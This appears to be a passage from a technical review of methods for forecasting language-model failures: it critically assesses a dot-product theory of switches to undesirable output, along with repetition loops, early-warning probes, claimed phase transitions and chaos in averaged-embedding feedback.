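The sentence labels provide a real test, but their definition of undesirable was broad. It included off-topic and degenerate text, which small models often produce in a 300-token passage. The two negation cases appear to be the only ones without an undesirable sentence. If so, a rule that always predicts undesirable output would also be right in 16 of the 18 cases.

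Johnson and Huo test their 16 correct predictions out of 18 against coin tosses, which gives p = 0.0007. Always predicting an immediate switch would be right 72% of the time, and the same test against that rate gives p of about 0.09. Both tests treat the 18 cases as independent, although the cases use only three questions and closely related models.

Johnson and Huo used the same phrases for all six models, so they could not tune the phrases to each model. This does not establish whether they chose the phrases and questions before seeing any of the models' answers. The choice of phrases matters because, when they resampled the six phrases, the direction of the prediction was uncertain for many individual cases. Their stronger evidence is that all six models leaned toward D on both the Earth and the vaccine questions.

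Shared words could explain this consistency. "Is the Earth flat?" has more words in common with "The Earth is flat" than with "The Earth is round", and the failures on negation suggest that the method is sensitive to such overlap. Johnson and Huo found that vectors from the first layer gave wrong predictions, which counts against a simple effect of word overlap at the input. Asking "Is the Earth round?" would test this more directly.

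Phrase length is another possible explanation, although this is an inference, not a published finding. In many transformers, the first token's vector is much longer than the others, so averaging over a short phrase gives a longer vector than averaging over a long one. In a later test with the flat-Earth question, the six undesirable phrases had 29 tokens in total and the six acceptable ones had 31. Dot products increase with vector length, so this small difference could favor D. Phrases with equal numbers of tokens would remove the problem.

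A stronger baseline than the always-immediate rule would use the model's own probabilities. After each question, an experimenter could calculate the probability the model gives each of the 12 phrases and predict the more likely group. For single-token answers, this amounts to checking the sign of the margin. The formula would be useful if it predicted delayed switches that this baseline missed.

### A larger model, chatbots and long conversations

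Johnson and Huo (2026), in *Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior*, added the 12-billion-parameter Pythia-12B to the six smaller models and reported 19 correct predictions out of 21. Only three of the 21 cases come from Pythia-12B. None of the seven models had been trained, as chatbots are, to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests.

They also measured C·(D − B) at each layer of Pythia-12B, where C is the average vector of the text so far. For the flat-Earth question, it was slightly negative, which favors B, in the first few layers, then became positive and grew to 405 times its early size. For the control question about France, it grew to only 25 times its early size. Vectors generally get longer as they pass through a model, which probably accounts for part of the growth in both cases.

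A test of the formula in a more complete architecture used a single transformer layer with ten attention heads, normalization and a feedforward block, run with 50 sets of random weights. D appeared in every run, at step 5 in 40 of them, compared with step 4 in the simple theory. But most of the attention weights were small random variations around the theory's simplified matrices. The test therefore shows that the prediction holds under small departures from the theory's assumptions, but not whether it holds for a trained model, whose weights are very different.

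The evidence from commercial chatbots is weaker because their internal vectors are not public. Johnson and Huo cite a study by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, which found harmful content in 53% of ChatGPT-4o's 1,200 responses to high-risk prompts. They point out that the rate varied by subject and that repeated prompts gave mixed results, as their theory would predict. Many other theories would predict the same, including the simple idea that some prompts are closer to a decision boundary than others.

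To study longer conversations, they analyzed chat logs that Stanford researchers had collected from 19 people who reported psychological harm. The logs contained 207,443 chatbot replies that followed some earlier conversation. They estimated how three features of the conversation changed the odds that the next reply would be undesirable.

| Feature of the conversation so far | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
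|---|---|---|
| Share of undesirable content | 4.73 | 3.48–6.42 |
| Undesirable content in the user's last message | 2.70 | 1.75–4.18 |
| Length | 1.04 | 0.92–1.17 |

An odds ratio of 1 means no effect. Johnson and Huo argue that only a theory like theirs explains this order, but it could also arise if each conversation had its own fixed rate of undesirable replies. The share of undesirable replies so far would then be a good estimate of that rate, and length would not matter. A fixed rate can't explain why undesirable replies also clustered within conversations, but changes of subject could. The analysis used labels attached to the messages, so it didn't test whether dot products inside a model caused the pattern.

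They describe the result as confirming a prediction they posted in April 2025, 11 months before the logs became public. The main text of the April paper derives a switch within a single response. It argues that material in the prompt can change when the switch happens, but it makes no forecast about conversation length or the share of undesirable content over many turns. The conversation analysis is therefore better read as a later extension of the theory than as a test of a forecast.

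### An outside test and the replies to objections

In *Testing the spin-bath view of self-attention*, Bhattacharjee and Lee (2025) tested the one-head picture in GPT-2, but not the formula for n*. They wrote 20 short factual prompts, each with a correct and an incorrect next word. For each of the model's 144 attention heads, they calculated how strongly the head should favor the correct word, then compared this with the difference between the two words' logits in the full model.

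The strongest correlation for any head was about −0.70. The negative sign means this head pushed against the answer the full model favored. Bhattacharjee and Lee interpret the result as strong evidence for the theory, but they selected the best of 144 heads. If the heads were independent and unrelated to the answers, there would be about a 10% chance of finding at least one correlation this strong.

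Bhattacharjee and Lee then removed attention heads from GPT-2 while it processed "Lions are carnivores. Cows are". The intact model wrongly preferred "omnivores" to "herbivores" by 0.85 logits. Removing the selected head changed this gap only to 0.88, while removing a comparison head with a low correlation widened it to 1.72. They conclude that the answer depends on many heads working together, which makes a theory with one effective head harder to justify.

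Johnson and Huo have responded to the objection that their model is too simple. In August 2025, they passed their example vectors through ten simulated layers and found that A, B and D moved closer together. They argued that the final layer of a commercial model may therefore resemble their small example. Their 2026 paper, *Simple picture of how output from ChatGPT-like AI shifts*, compares the theory to a paper plane, which leaves out most of modern aviation but still illustrates flight. It also reports that differences between competing dot products grew by up to 617 times through the layers of open models, so later layers amplify the competition instead of erasing it.

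The comparison is reasonable for explaining how a switch could happen, but a forecast has to meet a higher standard. George Washington University's *Media Tip Sheet* (2026) presents the theory as a way to understand the risks of medical advice from chatbots. Huo and Johnson suggest that many AI failures are a "foreseeable engineering risk", which would affect legal liability. Eighteen cases in small models and three in a larger one are too little evidence for applying the theory to medical advice or legal liability.

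Johnson and Huo acknowledge that safety training might separate B and D enough to prevent a switch for particular prompts. They argue that the competition between dot products would remain, so a new subject or a hostile prompt could bring the switch back. This is plausible, but it means that examples of well-behaved models can't easily refute the theory unless someone first measures B and D and predicts which prompts will fail.

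They propose running the formula alongside a model as a warning system. After each token, a program would compare the current vector with stored versions of B and D, which takes very little computation. The central quantity, C·(D − B), works like a linear probe whose direction comes from 12 chosen phrases instead of from training on labeled outputs. A fair test would fix the phrases in advance, use prompts with both good and bad outcomes, and compare the warnings with those from a trained probe and from the margin.

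## Repetition loops and whether they can be seen coming

A language model sometimes starts to repeat a word, a sentence or a whole paragraph and continues until it reaches its length limit. At a low temperature, for example, a small model may write "The number of schools in the United States" over and over. Repetition loops can occur under greedy decoding, like the switches from good output to bad in the previous section. A loop begins at a specific token, so researchers can check whether a warning came before or after it.

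Each repetition makes the next one more likely. Training text contains many repeated passages, such as refrains and lists, so models learn to copy. When the last few tokens match an earlier passage, attention can raise the logit of the token that came next in that passage. Each repetition, even an accidental one, adds another copy for the model to follow.

Farid measured this effect in GPT-2 and Pythia-160M. Each model continued 40 prompts for 320 tokens with greedy decoding, and in both models 37 of the 40 runs ended in a loop. A typical cycle was about 22 tokens long. For each cycle, Farid recorded the smallest margin, found where the model came closest to writing something else. In GPT-2, the median of these margins rose from 0.36 in the second cycle to 2.33 in the sixth and 3.63 in the twentieth.

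### How long a loop lasts

At temperatures above zero, a random draw can end a loop. Suppose only one other token competes with the repeated one, and the margin between them is Δ. The softmax then gives the chance of leaving the loop at each token as

1/(1 + exp(Δ/T)) ≈ exp(−Δ/T)

The approximation is good when the margin is several times the temperature. The average number of tokens before the model leaves is 1 divided by this chance. For a constant margin of 6, the results are:

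| Temperature | Average tokens before leaving | Chance of leaving within 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 163,000 | 0.6% |
| 0.7 | 5,300 | 17% |
| 1 | 400 | 92% |

The formula has the same form as the Arrhenius law for the speed of chemical reactions, with the margin in place of the energy barrier. In a real loop, many tokens compete at every position, and their chances add up. At low temperatures, the smallest margin in the cycle matters most.

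Farid found that the law closely fits the loops in both models, but this is mainly a check of the calculation because the law follows directly from the softmax. More informatively, the margin leveled off in most loops, at a median of 4.2 in GPT-2 and 3.6 in Pythia-160M, so the model would eventually leave the loop if the text could go on long enough. If the margin had kept growing steadily, the model could have stayed in the loop permanently at any temperature.

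Real texts have a length limit. If each cycle offers m ways out at a margin of Δ, the chance of leaving in one cycle is about m·exp(−Δ/T). Half of all runs are still looping after N cycles when N times this chance equals ln 2, which happens at a temperature of

T = Δ / ln(mN/ln 2)

This temperature falls very slowly as the text gets longer. In GPT-2, the measured median fell from 0.67 for one cycle to 0.40 for 1,024 cycles. Larger models were harder to get out of a loop. For 16 cycles, the median rose from 0.43 in a Pythia model with 70 million parameters to 0.64 in one with a billion.

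Top-p sampling, a common setting, can make a loop permanent. It restricts the program to the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen share, such as 90%. Once the repeated token exceeds that share by itself at every step, the program can't draw anything else. With a margin of 6 and a temperature of 1, the repeated token has a probability of 99.8%, so top-p sampling would turn a loop that lasts 400 tokens on average into an endless one.

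Many programs subtract a penalty from the logits of repeated tokens. *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* (Chen and Wang, 2026) shows that a penalty with a fixed maximum only raises the threshold for a permanent loop, which is how probable the model must find continuing the loop before it can no longer escape. A penalty of 2, for example, raises this threshold from 90% to 98.5%. A penalty that grows with every repetition can break stronger loops. The DRY method increases its penalty exponentially with the length of the repeated text, but the penalty stops growing if the loop contains a token that resets the count.

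### Changing the temperature during a run

Raising the temperature prevents loops but eventually makes the text incoherent. Farid generated 120 texts from each model at each of 12 temperatures. He counted a text as coherent if it was not unusually repetitive compared with human writing and another language model did not assign it too low a probability. This test does not measure whether the text is meaningful. The share of coherent texts peaked at a temperature of 0.8, with 82% for GPT-2 and 71% for Pythia-160M, and was below 25% at both 0.6 and 0.9.

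He then tried three ways of controlling GPT-2 during generation:

- Raising the temperature whenever a loop began reduced the share of texts that ended in an exact loop from 68% to 6%, at a starting temperature of 0.3. But 94% of the texts were still repetitive.
- Going back to the first token of the loop and drawing again removed all exact loops at a temperature of 0.5, but 91% of the texts were still repetitive.
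- Continually adjusting the temperature in response to repetition and surprise gave between 21% and 83% coherent texts.

None of these controllers clearly improved on the 82% from a fixed temperature of 0.8. Farid thinks this is because they change only how randomly the model samples, while the repeated text stays in the context and keeps making further repetition likely. He suggests editing the model's stored vectors or adding a steering vector, but has not tested either.

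A model can also get stuck without repeating itself exactly. Farid had Qwen3-0.6B reason step by step through 18 math problems. The model reached the answer 61% of the time at the developer's recommended temperature of 0.6, but only 28% of the time at 0.2. At the lower temperature, it kept rephrasing the same step, and 13 of the 18 attempts ran out of tokens. The sample is too small to establish the size of the difference.

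### Does the text go through a phase transition?

The change from repetitive to incoherent text as the temperature rises resembles a phase transition, such as a magnet losing its magnetization when heated. Nakaishi, Nishikawa and Hukushima (2024) tested this resemblance on text generated by Pythia-160M in *Phase transition in large language models and the criticality of natural languages*. They replaced each word with its part of speech and measured how strongly a proper noun at one position was associated with another farther on.

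At a temperature of 0.4, this correlation leveled off above zero, so even distant parts of the text remained related. At 1.6, it fell quickly toward zero. Near 1, it fell as a power of the distance, as in human writing. The researchers also added up the correlations across the whole text and divided by its length. The result kept growing with the length of the text below a temperature of about 1, but stopped growing above it. They conclude that the result would become infinite in an infinitely long text, which would make the change a true phase transition.

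Ruan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Criticality in Large Language Model Temperature Scaling*, found a sharp peak in a related measure in Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. They caution that their method comes from the study of magnets in equilibrium, and text generation is not an equilibrium process. Researchers also disagree about the temperature at which the transition occurs. *States of LLM-generated Texts and Phase Transitions between them* (2025) reports a transition at 0.8, whereas an earlier study with a similar setup found it at 0.1.

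Correlations that fall as a power of distance are weak evidence of a critical temperature by themselves. Kühn and Rosenow (2026), in *Power-Law Correlations Without Apparent Temperature-Tuned Criticality in Fixed-Tree Hierarchical Languages*, built an artificial language in which a branching tree of rules generates each text. They could calculate next-token probabilities exactly, without training a model. Correlations followed a power law at every temperature they could measure, and the exponent changed smoothly with temperature.

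This is because two tokens that are far apart in the text can be fairly close on the tree, where the distance along the branches grows only with the logarithm of the distance in the text. A correlation that falls exponentially along the branches therefore falls as a power law in the text. Kühn and Rosenow do not rule out a transition in real models, and their artificial texts never showed the leveling off that Nakaishi and colleagues found, which is stronger evidence of a transition than the power law.

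The mathematics of random processes nevertheless gives a general reason to doubt that the transition is a true one, though this is an inference and not a finding of these papers. Most models read only a fixed number of recent tokens. At any temperature above zero, ordinary sampling gives every token some chance, so such a model can eventually get from any passage to any other. In a system like this, correlations always die out over a long enough distance, and average behavior depends smoothly on temperature.

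The time needed to leave a loop grows exponentially as the temperature falls, so the change can still look sharp in texts of about 1,000 tokens. If this explanation is right, the apparent transition temperature should fall slowly as researchers study longer texts.

### Slower recovery and rising variance

Nakaishi and colleagues also found that the statistics of the text took longer to settle when the temperature was near 1. Researchers who study climate and ecosystems call this critical slowing down and use it as a warning sign of a bifurcation.

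In the earlier example of a fold, the left resting point vanishes at about h = 0.385. After a small push, x returns to that point at a rate of 3x² − 1, which is 2 when h = 0 but only 0.19 when h = 0.38. Under random noise of constant strength, the variance of x is inversely proportional to this rate, so the variance grows about tenfold between those two values of h. Successive measurements of x also become more alike because each disturbance lasts longer.

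These signs can fail when noise causes the jump. If h stays at 0, an unlucky series of pushes can still carry x across the boundary, but the recovery rate stays at 2 and the variance doesn't change beforehand, so past measurements contain no sign of the jump. Sevinchan, Roesch and colleagues (2026) add in *In-context learning to predict critical transitions in dynamical systems* that the signs may also fail when a parameter changes too quickly for the system to keep up. Even before a bifurcation, detecting the signs requires long records from a system that stays near its resting state.

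A repetition loop has features of both a sudden jump and a gradual change. The temperature and the model's weights stay fixed during a run, and a single random draw can start the first repetition, which suggests a jump without warning. But the context changes with every token and might gradually move the model toward a loop. Only experiments can show whether this happens early enough to give useful warning.

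### Probes that look for a coming loop

De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026) ran such an experiment in *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, using three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters: Apertus, Llama 3.1 and Mistral. Each model answered 3,630 prompts ten times, at a temperature of 0.7 with top-p sampling. The prompts covered mathematics, programming, medical reasoning and general instructions. A response counted as a loop only if it repeated itself until it reached the 4,096-token limit. Loops made up 3% to 9% of the responses to the main test prompts.

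Claude Sonnet 5 read every response that reached the limit, decided whether it was a loop and marked where the loop began. The researchers then checked all the labels in the test data by hand, but kept Claude's labels in the training data. The check mattered most for Apertus, where Claude had sometimes marked the start hundreds of tokens too late. With that error, an alarm raised after the loop began could appear to have come before it.

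A loop's onset is the first token of the first copy, before anything has repeated. De Negri and colleagues trained linear probes to recognize both the 256 tokens before the onset and the loop itself. They set each probe's threshold so that at most 5% of healthy responses in a separate set would trigger an alarm.

The standard probes read the model's own residual stream at one layer. The adapted probes read a copy of the model whose earlier layers were trained further to make loops easier to recognize, so they need more computation. The third column of the table gives the early-warning rate, the share of detected loops in which the first alarm came before the onset. The fourth column gives the same rate for alarms placed at random.

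| Model | Probe | Early-warning rate | Random alarms | Median first alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Standard | 66% | 25% | 172 tokens before |
| Apertus | Adapted | 72% | 25% | 232 tokens before |
| Llama | Standard | 59% | 34% | 137 tokens before |
| Llama | Adapted | 58% | 34% | 182 tokens before |
| Mistral | Standard | 26% | 17% | 108 tokens after |
| Mistral | Adapted | 39% | 17% | 44 tokens after |

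The probes usually gave advance warning of a loop in two of the models. In Mistral, they detected almost every loop, but mostly after it had begun.

De Negri and colleagues also tested simple rules based on how repetitive the text had been or how confident the model was in its next token. None warned much more often than random alarms. The confidence rules warned less often, which fits Farid's finding that margins grow after a loop begins. The probes' advantage suggests that the internal vectors contain information about a coming loop that these simple measures miss.

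Some of that information may only be the length of the response. In Apertus and Llama, loops usually started after the point where a healthy response would have ended, and the probes also flagged more tokens in long healthy responses. Testing the probes on healthy and looping responses of equal length would help show how much they rely on length.

The warnings were less reliable on new kinds of prompt. De Negri and colleagues kept two sources, competitive programming and medical reasoning, out of the training data. On these, the standard probes still detected nearly every loop, but their early-warning rate fell to 0.20 for Llama and 0.12 for Mistral. Random alarms had rates of 0.14 for Llama and 0.20 for Mistral, so Mistral's probe did worse than chance.

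The threshold may explain part of this drop. Fewer than 1% of healthy responses to the new prompts set off an alarm, well below the 5% limit, so the threshold was stricter than it needed to be. On the main test prompts, lowering the limit to 1% caused a similar drop, from 59% to 18% for Llama and from 26% to 8% for Mistral. Resetting the threshold for the new prompts might recover some of the warnings.

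The adapted probes did better on average, but not on every subject. Llama's adapted probe gave early warning of 95% of the loops in programming but only 2% of those in medical reasoning.

It is also unclear how much warning is enough. In Farid's small models, the margins were still small in the second cycle, so an alarm shortly after the onset might leave time to act. But when Farid went back to the first token of a loop, most of the new texts were repetitive too. An earlier alarm could show how much farther back to go, but De Negri and colleagues did not test having a program act on the alarms.

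### Why a near-perfect detection score says nothing about timing

Researchers usually evaluate such probes by their AUC, which here measures how well the scores separate looping responses from healthy ones. Every probe in the table, including those for Mistral, has an AUC above 0.99. De Negri and colleagues calculated the AUC using the highest token score in each response. A loop that fills thousands of tokens has many chances to produce a high score, and the AUC is the same whether the highest score comes before the loop or near its end.

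A high AUC can be misleading. A rule that raises an alarm only at token 4,096, the length limit, has an AUC of 0.999 for Apertus, because every loop reaches that limit and very few healthy responses do. But its median alarm comes 3,276 tokens after the loop begins, too late to prevent any of the repetition.

De Negri and colleagues also altered the scores of one probe with an AUC of 0.9998. With a false-alarm limit of 1%, the original scores gave early warning of 24% of loops. That share fell to 1% when only the highest score in each response was kept, and rose to 96% when the original scores were shuffled within each response. The AUC was the same in all three cases because each response's highest score never changed.

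The same problem occurs in medicine. De Negri and colleagues cite a study of a hospital system for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The system's AUC was 0.87 over all predictions, but only 0.62 over those made before patients met the criteria for sepsis. A fair test of early warning therefore needs a labeled onset and an alarm threshold chosen in advance.

### Predictions from the prompt alone

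The earliest possible warning comes before the model writes anything. In *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, Ashok and May (2025) trained linear probes on Llama 3.1 8B's internal vectors at the last token of the prompt to predict whether the model would later refuse to answer or break a required format. The probes made a prediction only when their confidence reached a level at which they had been right at least 90% of the time on a separate set of examples.

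For refusals, the probes made a prediction on 83% of a set of harmful and harmless requests, and on 15% and 44% of two sets that mixed answerable and unanswerable questions. More than 90% of these predictions were correct. Errors in JSON were harder to predict. On one of three sets of questions, the probes made no predictions, and on the other two their accuracy was at least 84%. The probes generally did worse when the model's response was longer.

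The high figure for harmful requests is weaker evidence than it seems. Ashok and May had told the model to refuse malicious requests, so a probe could do well by detecting obvious malice. A probe that makes no prediction when its confidence is low is also likely to skip requests near the boundary between answering and refusing, where small changes matter most.

As with false answers, a probe that reads only the prompt can at best predict how often a model that samples randomly will fall into a loop. Farid lists predicting a loop's onset from the prompt and weights as an open problem. A first test could use De Negri and colleagues' data to see whether a probe can predict how many of the ten responses to each prompt end in a loop.

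## Chaos in a language model fed its own averaged output

Nobody can yet calculate from a model's weights when its text will fall into a repetition loop. Jones made such calculations for a modified form of generation, in which the model receives an average of all possible tokens instead of a single one. Each token enters a language model as a vector called its *embedding*. After every step, the program multiplies each token's embedding by its probability and uses the sum as the next input. If "cat" has a probability of 60% and "dog" 40%, the next input is 60% of the embedding for "cat" plus 40% of the embedding for "dog".

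The averaged output can vary continuously, unlike ordinary text, which changes only by whole tokens. In a dense model, the loop is therefore a smooth dynamical system that can run indefinitely, so attractors and Lyapunov exponents have their usual meaning.

### Methods that reason without choosing words

Several recent methods for improving reasoning use similar loops. Soft Thinking feeds back an average like this one, though its published version includes only the most probable tokens. Coconut feeds back the model's last internal vector, and Mixture of Inputs combines a sampled token with the probabilities used to sample it. Backour (2026) explains in *The Dynamics of Continuous Mixture Collapse in Language Models* that choosing a token discards the alternatives, while a continuous vector might keep several lines of reasoning open.

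Existing models often fail to preserve the alternatives in an averaged input. Backour mixed three words for things of different colors, such as blood, grass and sky, giving the first word half the weight, and asked models for the color of the mixture. On average, the models gave the first word's color a probability of 99.5% instead of 50%.

A two-token version of the loop shows one reason. Let u be the share of token A in the mixture minus the share of token B. If the logits follow the mixture exactly and have no overall bias, the next value of u is

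tanh(Lu/2)

The function tanh is an S-shaped curve between −1 and 1, with a slope of 1 at zero. L measures how differently the model continues after the two tokens. If the logit for A's continuation is 4 higher than the logit for B's after token A, and 4 lower after token B, then L is 4.

At u = 0, an even mixture, the slope of the rule is L/2, so L = 2 is the critical value of a pitchfork bifurcation. If the mixture starts at 55% A and 45% B, u is 0.1. With L = 4, u rises to 0.20, 0.38 and 0.64 in the first three steps and levels off at 0.96, or 98% A. With L = 1, it falls to 0.05, then 0.025, and approaches zero. The original mixture disappears in both cases. Backour found that L was mostly above 2 in two open models, Qwen3.5-4B and Gemma-4-E4B-it, so small majorities usually grew.

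For a constant positive L, this rule can't produce chaos because the curve always rises, so u moves steadily toward a resting point. Chaos requires a rule that both stretches small differences and folds distant states back together, and a full language model can do both.

### Why competition between unlike tokens raises sensitivity

Jones mainly studied Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model whose embeddings contain 896 numbers each. A fixed prompt tells the model that it is talking with another AI and ends with the greeting "Hello!". One input vector x follows the prompt. Each new average replaces the previous one in the same position, so the context never grows. The rule is

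F(x) = Σ pₜ(x) eₜ

where eₜ is the embedding of token t and pₜ(x) is its probability at temperature T. Its derivative, which describes how the next input responds to a small change in x, is

DF(x) = (1/T) · C(x) · J(x)

The formula gives the effect of a small change in x after one step. J is the derivative of the transformer, so the final vector changes by J times the change in x. This changes the logits, which are divided by T, giving the factor 1/T. The softmax then moves probability toward the tokens whose logits rose more than average. C, the covariance of the embeddings under the model's probabilities, measures how far this shift moves the average embedding. In models with separate input and output vectors for each token, C is the covariance between the two sets.

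If only two tokens are possible, with probabilities p and 1 − p and embeddings a distance d apart, the size of C is p(1 − p)d². The table shows this value divided by T for d = 1.

| Logit gap between the tokens | T = 1 | T = 0.5 | T = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.0005 |

Lowering the temperature makes the loop more sensitive when two tokens are tied and much less sensitive when one has a clear lead. The loop is also less sensitive when the two tokens have similar embeddings, because swapping their probabilities doesn't move the average much. Reducing the distance d between the embeddings from 1 to 0.1 makes every value in the table 100 times smaller.

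Jones proves that at a high enough temperature, all starting points lead to the same resting state. The proof assumes the worst case at every step, so in Qwen2.5-0.5B it guarantees this only at temperatures in the thousands or higher. In long scans of four models without steering, the highest temperature with chaos was about 1.9. As the temperature approaches zero, the loop behaves like greedy decoding unless the leading tokens are nearly tied.

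The transformer's layers are also necessary for chaos in this model. Without them, each step would lower a quantity similar to energy, so the loop would always settle down.

Jones also varied the strength of the steering vector for philosophical text. At the same temperature, the final conversion of vectors into an average embedding stretched differences about 13 times as much per step in chaotic runs as in nearly unsteered ones. The stretching inside the network was almost the same in both, so steering contributed to chaos mainly by making more tokens compete.

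### Repeating text next to chaos

To measure the Lyapunov exponent, Jones ran two copies of the loop from inputs about a millionth apart. After each step, the program recorded how much the gap had grown and reset it to its original size. Jones counted a run as chaotic if the exponent was above 0.001 and the loop did not repeat with any period up to 32 steps.

In a map of 512 temperatures by 512 steering strengths, 30% of the settings were chaotic. Most of the others produced repeating text when the most probable token was read off at each step. At one temperature, a steering vector with 6.42% of the length of a typical internal vector produced "The existence", paragraph after paragraph. At 6.52%, the text alternated irregularly between "The question" and "The existence". With a different starting input, the loop produced "is it is it" at both strengths.

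The 30% figure includes some runs that eventually settled. Jones followed 192 of the chaotic settings for 100,000 steps, and 143 of them did not reach a loop in that time. If that sample is representative, about 22% of the settings in the map stay chaotic for at least that long.

Chaos also appeared in much larger models. The study covered 15 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and temperature alone produced chaos in 11 of the 14 dense models that Jones tested without steering. With steering, 20.8% of the settings in a map of Llama-3.3-70B were chaotic, compared with only 0.6% (6 of 1,024) in Qwen2.5-72B. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, steering in random directions produced at least as much chaos as steering toward philosophy, so the subject of the steering vector does not explain the chaos. Changing the prompt moved the chaotic regions but never eliminated them.

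The chaos isn't always visible in the text. Along one line of settings, Jones found 182 chaotic runs, and in 65 of them the most probable tokens repeated exactly for all 2,000 recorded steps. In one of these, the text repeated a cycle of seven tokens, but the probability of the last token kept changing between 0.235 and 0.254 without repeating. A program that read only the text would classify this run as an ordinary loop.

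### Proving that a loop exists

A long computer run can suggest that a text repeats forever, but rounding errors prevent it from proving this. Jones therefore used *interval arithmetic*, which replaces each number with a range that is certain to contain the exact value.

The proof starts with a tiny box around each point of a suspected cycle. A computer calculates ranges for the model's output and derivative over each whole box. These ranges imply that the boxes contain exactly one periodic orbit. The proof then shows that going around the cycle enough times shrinks every small difference, so the orbit attracts nearby states. The calculation uses all 24 layers, the full vocabulary and the stored weights.

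Jones proved that Qwen2.5-0.5B has three attracting orbits. One has eight steps. The other two occur at the same temperature and steering strength. One of these repeats "is it", and the other repeats a blank line followed by "The existence". At those settings, the starting input determines which of the two stable texts appears.

The proofs give little information about how easily the loop reaches these texts. For the "is it" cycle, they guarantee convergence only from inputs whose coordinates all lie within about 10⁻²⁰⁵ of the cycle's center. They do not cover the usual starting input, and no proof shows that any of the observed chaos lasts forever.

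### Forecasting how long the loop lingers

At another temperature, the "is it" cycle vanishes in a fold when the steering strength exceeds 6.28%. Just past the fold, the loop still slows down near the place where the cycle used to be. A simple equation describes the delay. Let x change at the rate

x′ = e + x²

The fold is at e = 0. For small positive e, no resting point is left, but x still moves very slowly near zero. The time it takes to pass from far below zero to far above it is

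∫ dx/(e + x²) = π/√e

For e = 0.0001, this is about 314 time units, and x spends half of that time between −0.01 and 0.01. Dividing e by four doubles the delay.

For the language model, Jones used a similar rule in which one iterate is one trip around the former cycle, or two steps for "is it". Each iterate changes the position u by

aε + bu²

where ε is the distance past the fold. The numbers a and b come from the network's first and second derivatives, without any fitting to observed delays. At ε = 0.000003, the rule predicted that crossing a chosen stretch would take 144 iterates, and the model took 144. At ε = 0.0001, both numbers were 14.

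Jones then tested the method on four other folds in two rounds of 24 forecasts, fixing the forecasts before running the model. Jones calculated each delay both by repeating the rule step by step and by treating the motion as continuous, as in the integral above. The continuous forecasts came within one iterate of the measured delay in all 24 cases in the first round and 18 in the second, or 42 of 48 overall.

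This total slightly overstates how well the forecasts did. The main forecast in the first round was the step-by-step one, which succeeded in 23 cases. Jones switched to the continuous forecast after seeing the results. Counting only the main forecast of each round gives 41 successes out of 48, and using the step-by-step forecast throughout gives 39. Some first-round delays were also only a few iterates long, so it was easy to forecast them to within one iterate. In the second round, every forecast was for a delay of at least eight iterates.

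All six misses came from one fold, where a six-step cycle vanished. Runs that started halfway through the slow stretch took as long as predicted, but most of those that started at its entrance finished earlier than predicted. The longest forecast was 155 iterates, for example, but two runs took 149 and 150. The six errors ranged from 3.1% to 5.2%. Jones suggests that the rule may leave out important higher-order terms or that the path through the slow stretch may curve, but the test can't distinguish between these explanations. Because all six misses were early finishes at the same fold, they probably reflect one flaw in the approximation.

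The runs in this test began at chosen points, but a loop running freely returns to the slow stretch at a point that the rule does not predict. When forecasts started from the measured point of return, the typical forecast was 4% to 8% too short, and individual delays differed from their forecasts by up to 71%. The method can therefore estimate when the loop will leave the slow stretch, but not when it will next return. Unlike the probes for repetition loops, it needs no labeled examples, but someone must first locate the fold using the model's weights.

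### The same calculation in a different batch

Chaos also determines whether rounding errors grow. Jones ran each of 192 chaotic loops and 192 periodic loops twice from the same starting input, changing only how the program grouped calculations into batches. With 64-bit numbers, the two runs produced different text in 173 of the chaotic loops but only 7 of the periodic ones. When the matrix sizes stayed fixed, both runs were identical.

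This contrast depends on high precision. In the 16-bit BF16 format, the internal states of almost all the loops, including the periodic ones, separated within one or two steps.

The effect on answers was less clear. Changing the batch size altered 21% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers to 256 grade-school math problems under Soft Thinking and 2.3% under ordinary greedy decoding. But 17.6% of the answers still changed when Jones ran the Soft Thinking program and fed back only the most probable token, so averaging the tokens can't explain most of the difference.

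Unfinished reasoning explains much of the instability in other models. Jones repeated the comparison on three models trained for reasoning, and nearly all the changed answers came from problems where a model had reached a length limit. When the models finished within the limits, 3 of 480 answers changed with Soft Thinking and none of 477 with ordinary sampling.

### From a fixed window to ordinary text

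The detailed results on folds and proofs come mainly from Qwen2.5-0.5B, with a fixed prompt and a single changing input. Chaos can persist when a model reads a larger window of its past averages. Qwen2.5-7B behaved chaotically at more than four in five of the tested temperatures when it read its last 8 or 16 averages, compared with one in three when it read only the latest average.

Random sampling disrupts some of the pattern. When Jones replaced the exact average with the average of eight sampled tokens, the typical delay near a vanished cycle fell from 120 steps to 7.8. Jones does not claim that ordinary sampled text is chaotic in the same sense, and the work did not test any safety property.

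In *Chaos in reason*, Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) make the broader claim that a language model shows signs of chaos when it writes out its reasoning step by step. Most of their evidence comes from a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 under greedy decoding. They slightly changed the embeddings of a prompt and compared the model's internal vectors as it generated the two resulting texts.

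In about 90% of pairs, both runs began with the same tokens. The distance between their internal vectors stayed small or shrank until a token differed, then jumped, and the texts quickly separated. An exponential curve fitted this pattern poorly, and Jaca and colleagues acknowledge that choosing whole tokens prevents a robust estimate of the Lyapunov exponent. They instead measured how many tokens passed before the first difference.

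Farid states that the exponent for ordinary generation "has not been measured for language models". A table in the same paper cites work by Jones and by Jaca and colleagues as evidence that nearby generations diverge. The two statements are compatible because Jaca and colleagues measured divergence without obtaining a reliable exponent, and Jones measured exponents in a different system.

The choice of system matters because researchers have measured Lyapunov exponents for several repeated operations.

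In *What Iterated Self-Feeding Probes of Language Models Measure*, Vera Zúñiga (2026) arranged tokens in a ring and had a model repeatedly replace each token based on its neighbors. She ran this on two rings that initially differed in one token, using the same random numbers for both. An exponent measured how fast the number of differences between the rings grew.

| Repeated operation | Model | Lyapunov exponent |
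|---|---|---|
| Feeding back the average (Jones) | Qwen2.5-0.5B, three chaotic settings | 0.10, 0.20 and 0.44 per step |
| Replacing the tokens in a ring (Vera Zúñiga) | Pythia-410M | 0.18 per pass around the ring |
| Applying the next layer (Farid) | Pythia-70M | 1.1 to 1.2 per layer |

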